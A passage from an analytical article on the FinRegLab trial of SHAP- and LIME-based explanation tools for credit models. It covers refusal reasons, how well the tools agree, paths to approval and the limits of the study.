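### Why the sign of the SHAP value mattered

A feature with a large negative SHAP value counted in the applicant's favour. Suppose a refused applicant has these attributions, in percentage points of default risk:

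| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Late card payments | +9 |
| Mortgage record | −8 |
| Card utilisation | +7 |
| Recent inquiries | +4 |
| Length of credit history | +3 |

A tool that ignores the sign would list the mortgage record, the applicant's main strength, as the second reason for refusal and leave out the short credit history. It would score worse on both tests, because other people with equally good mortgage records are more likely to be approved and a record that is already good has little room to improve. If the strength is a yes-or-no feature, the main perturbation test flips it, which makes the application worse. This may be why one of the two tools that ignored the sign raised the estimated default by 8 points on the logistic regression.

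Complex models probably make the problem worse because they split the effect of one weakness across many features. Late payments might appear as a dozen separate measures, each adding a point or two, so a single favourable feature can more easily rank in the top four.

LIME has a different weakness in its linear approximation, which suits a logistic regression, a weighted sum until its last step, but not a model that relies on thresholds and interactions. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may explain why LIME did so much better on the logistic regression. However, two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the trial cannot show how much of their poor performance was due to LIME itself.

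The perturbation test also required each tool to indicate which direction of change would help. For the random and correlated features, the researchers took the direction from SHAP. A LIME tool that identified an important feature but got its direction wrong could therefore do worse than random features. The same error might not affect a US refusal letter, because lenders do not have to explain in it how a factor affected the decision.

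### How much the fidelity results prove

The two tests rank the methods differently for the logistic regression. Positive SHAP values did better than LIME on the neighbour test, where 9% of neighbours were approved against 18% for LIME. But changing the features LIME named lowered estimated default by 12 points, against 7 for SHAP, so a lender that ran only this perturbation test would have preferred LIME. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in the same way, since one test holds the named features fixed and the other changes them.

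Random features are an easy baseline to beat, especially for the complex models. The 652 features included many flags for missing or extreme values, and one company removed 152 of the 652 as duplicates, so four features picked at random will often include some that hardly affect the estimate. The positive SHAP tools also consistently beat correlated features, which is much better evidence in their favor.

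Even these tools had small effects on the complex models. A fall of 4 points gets an applicant below the 10% limit only if the estimate started at 14% or lower, and the best tool reversed 15% of refusals. Yet almost all of the neighbours were refused. Blattner and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations between features. Someone who matches the applicant on payments 90 days late will probably have a similar number of payments 30 and 60 days late, and the model uses all three. The perturbation test changes only the 90-day figure.

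A tool can therefore score well on the nearest-neighbour test because of features it did not name. If a model used only the 60-day figure, a tool that wrongly named the 30-day figure would still find neighbours whom the model mostly refused. The perturbation test would catch this mistake, so a lender needs both.

Four of the companies also submitted their own credit models, with 20 to 1,306 features. On five of these models, the perturbation test reversed between 11% and 38% of refusals. The named features outperformed their correlated counterparts between 62% and 100% of the time on the four models where the researchers could make the comparison. These results depend on the design of the model as well as the quality of the explanation, so they are weak evidence of how the same tool would work on a lender's existing model.

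### Whether the tools gave the same reasons

Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four reasons two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. They then repeated the count after sorting the features into groups. One scheme had 14 groups based on the kind of information, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency. Another had four groups based on the loan product, and a third combined the two into 56 groups. The table gives the average number of shared reasons, out of four:

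| Tools | Model | Exact feature | 56 groups | 14 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive SHAP values | Logistic regression | 2.38 | 2.60 | 2.71 | 3.17 |
| Positive SHAP values | Complex | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| LIME | Logistic regression | 1.14 | 2.44 | 2.64 | 3.60 |
| LIME | Complex | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

On the complex models, even two good tools usually agreed on fewer than two of the four reasons. Blattner and colleagues say that most of the disagreement among good tools disappears after accounting for groups and correlations. Their table supports this only for the four product groups, which remove more than half of the disagreement, but "mortgage" or "credit card" would be far too vague as a reason for refusal. With 14 groups, the average number of differing reasons falls from 2.21 to 1.75, or about a fifth.

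Grouping also made the weaker tools agree. On the logistic regression, the LIME tools shared more reasons than the SHAP tools once there were only four groups. Some of the increase must therefore come simply from having fewer possible answers. (The study's average for all nine tools on complex models with four groups, 3.51, cannot be right. Given the other averages, it would require a SHAP tool and a LIME tool to share more than four reasons out of four.)

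The researchers also measured how closely the named features were related. On the complex models, the reasons given by two positive SHAP tools had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for the LIME tools. This suggests that the good tools often described similar information in different ways, although exact matches probably account for much of the 45, since a feature correlates perfectly with itself.

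Disagreement can also come from the models. When the same positive SHAP tool explained the same applicant under XGBoost and under the complex neural network, only 30% of the reasons matched, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Two models can reach similar estimates from different features, so the mismatch is not necessarily an error. But a lender that replaces its model should expect to give many applicants different reasons, even if its approval rate hardly changes.

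### A path to approval within a year

The second task went beyond what US law requires. Companies had to find a small set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within 12 months. The researchers told the companies which features could change in a year and in which direction, and gave them the largest changes that people in the data had made. Blattner and colleagues call this a test of usability, but it did not measure the time or effort needed to use an explanation.

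Some companies started from the features with the largest SHAP values and tried changes until the model approved the applicant. One looked for a group of approved applicants that the refused person could most easily come to resemble. Two used search algorithms to look for the fewest and smallest changes.

| Model | Tool | Changes per applicant | Refusals reversed | Changes beyond any seen in a year |
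|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Average of five | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| | Most successful | 4 | 100% | 52% |
| | Least successful | 4 | 6% | 21% |
| Small neural network | Average of four | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| | Most successful | 4 | 100% | 32% |
| | Least successful | 4 | 28% | 11% |
| XGBoost | Average of four | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| | Most successful | 235 | 98% | 28% |
| | Least successful | 4 | 7% | 16% |
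| Complex neural network | Average of four | 137 | 27% | 43% |
| | Most successful | 538 | 73% | 31% |
| | Least successful | 4 | 16% | 27% |

For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but more than half of those changes were larger than any that the data showed over a year. For XGBoost, the average of 62 changes comes almost entirely from one tool, which proposed 235. The other three must have proposed about four each, and they reversed only about 15% of refusals. The most successful tool for the complex neural network changed 538 of the 652 features, which no applicant could use as advice. (The neural network's average of 27% is also inconsistent with the rows below it, which imply at least 30%.)

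Changing a few features rarely changes a complex model's decision because each feature has a small effect and the calculation holds the others fixed. If an applicant pays off a credit card, their total debt, average balance and utilisation all improve. A tool that changes only the card balance misses most of this benefit, so the test may understate what people can achieve. Blattner and colleagues point out that the test may also overstate what people can achieve, because the applicant might pay off the card with a personal loan. Predicting the full effect of an action requires causal knowledge that the credit data alone cannot provide.

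The task was also hard because the sample included people so far above the 10% limit that no realistic change would get them approved within a year. The study does not separate them from people who narrowly failed, for whom advice would be most useful. Results were more encouraging for two of the company models, where about three changes per applicant reversed 27% and 31% of refusals. Almost none of these changes went beyond what real people had done.

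The reasons for refusal often did not indicate which path a company would propose. For the three models other than the logistic regression, a company's reasons and path typically had one feature in common, and for 25% to 37% of applicants they had none. Different companies also proposed different paths. For XGBoost, two companies' paths had no feature in common for 88% of applicants, though the researchers did not check whether some of those paths involved closely related features. Several paths can be correct for the same person, so this disagreement is less worrying than disagreement about the reasons.

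### What the trial did not test

The trial could rank the tools against one another and against random or correlated features. It could not measure how often any tool was right, as a test with a planted rule would, because the correct reasons were not known.

The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies. This prevented the companies from using their knowledge of lending, so their products might do better in normal use. The researchers also could not test the next step, in which the lender translates technical features into the reasons that applicants read, though few of the companies offered that service.

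The translation matters more for complex models, because hundreds of small contributions have to fit into about four phrases. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) therefore recommends grouping the contributions carefully, but it also describes a problem that grouping alone cannot solve. Suppose late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. A letter that mentions only the late payments leaves out part of the reason. If it also mentions the size of the mortgage, the applicant may pay that down too quickly and fall behind on other loans.

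The trial did not vary the reference group either. Blattner and colleagues suggest that future research compare applicants with all approved borrowers, with only the strongest and with only the weakest. As in the earlier scorecard example, the choice of reference group could matter as much as the differences between vendors.

The study's only claim about latency is that the tools can "meet the speed requirements of desktop underwriting and digital lending". It reports no times, hardware or costs. The researchers left the open-source tools out of the path-to-approval task because of "processing constraints", which suggests that computing time was a problem for at least part of the work. No loan officers or applicants used the explanations. The FCA later tested how consumers read such explanations, but it used invented algorithms rather than the output of commercial tools.

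### Evidence since 2023

No later independent trial appears to have compared commercial lending tools on this scale. Zest AI's *Model Explainability Reexplained* (2025) states that the company has empirically validated the accuracy of its Shapley-based reasons. Zest AI took part in the FinRegLab study, but the results are anonymous, so they cannot be used to check this claim. Regulators are developing their own tests. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that would let financial supervisors check banks' AI models themselves. The project is a collaboration with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA. It was still under way in August 2025 and had not announced any results.

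The closest comparison is an academic test of the explanation methods rather than the commercial products. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined whether explanations name features that a person could change to get a different decision. On a dataset of home equity credit lines, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations named none. One SHAP explanation listed the person's average account age and use of revolving credit, although no change the person could make would have altered the prediction.

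These percentages are not directly comparable with the FinRegLab results, where companies could combine several changes and choose different features from the ones they gave as reasons. But both studies found that an explanation of a refusal is usually poor advice. The 2024 study also tested versions of SHAP that account for which features people can change. These named more useful features, but for a logistic regression on the same dataset, only 0.2% of the explanations consisted entirely of features that could help. The problem therefore affects simple models too.
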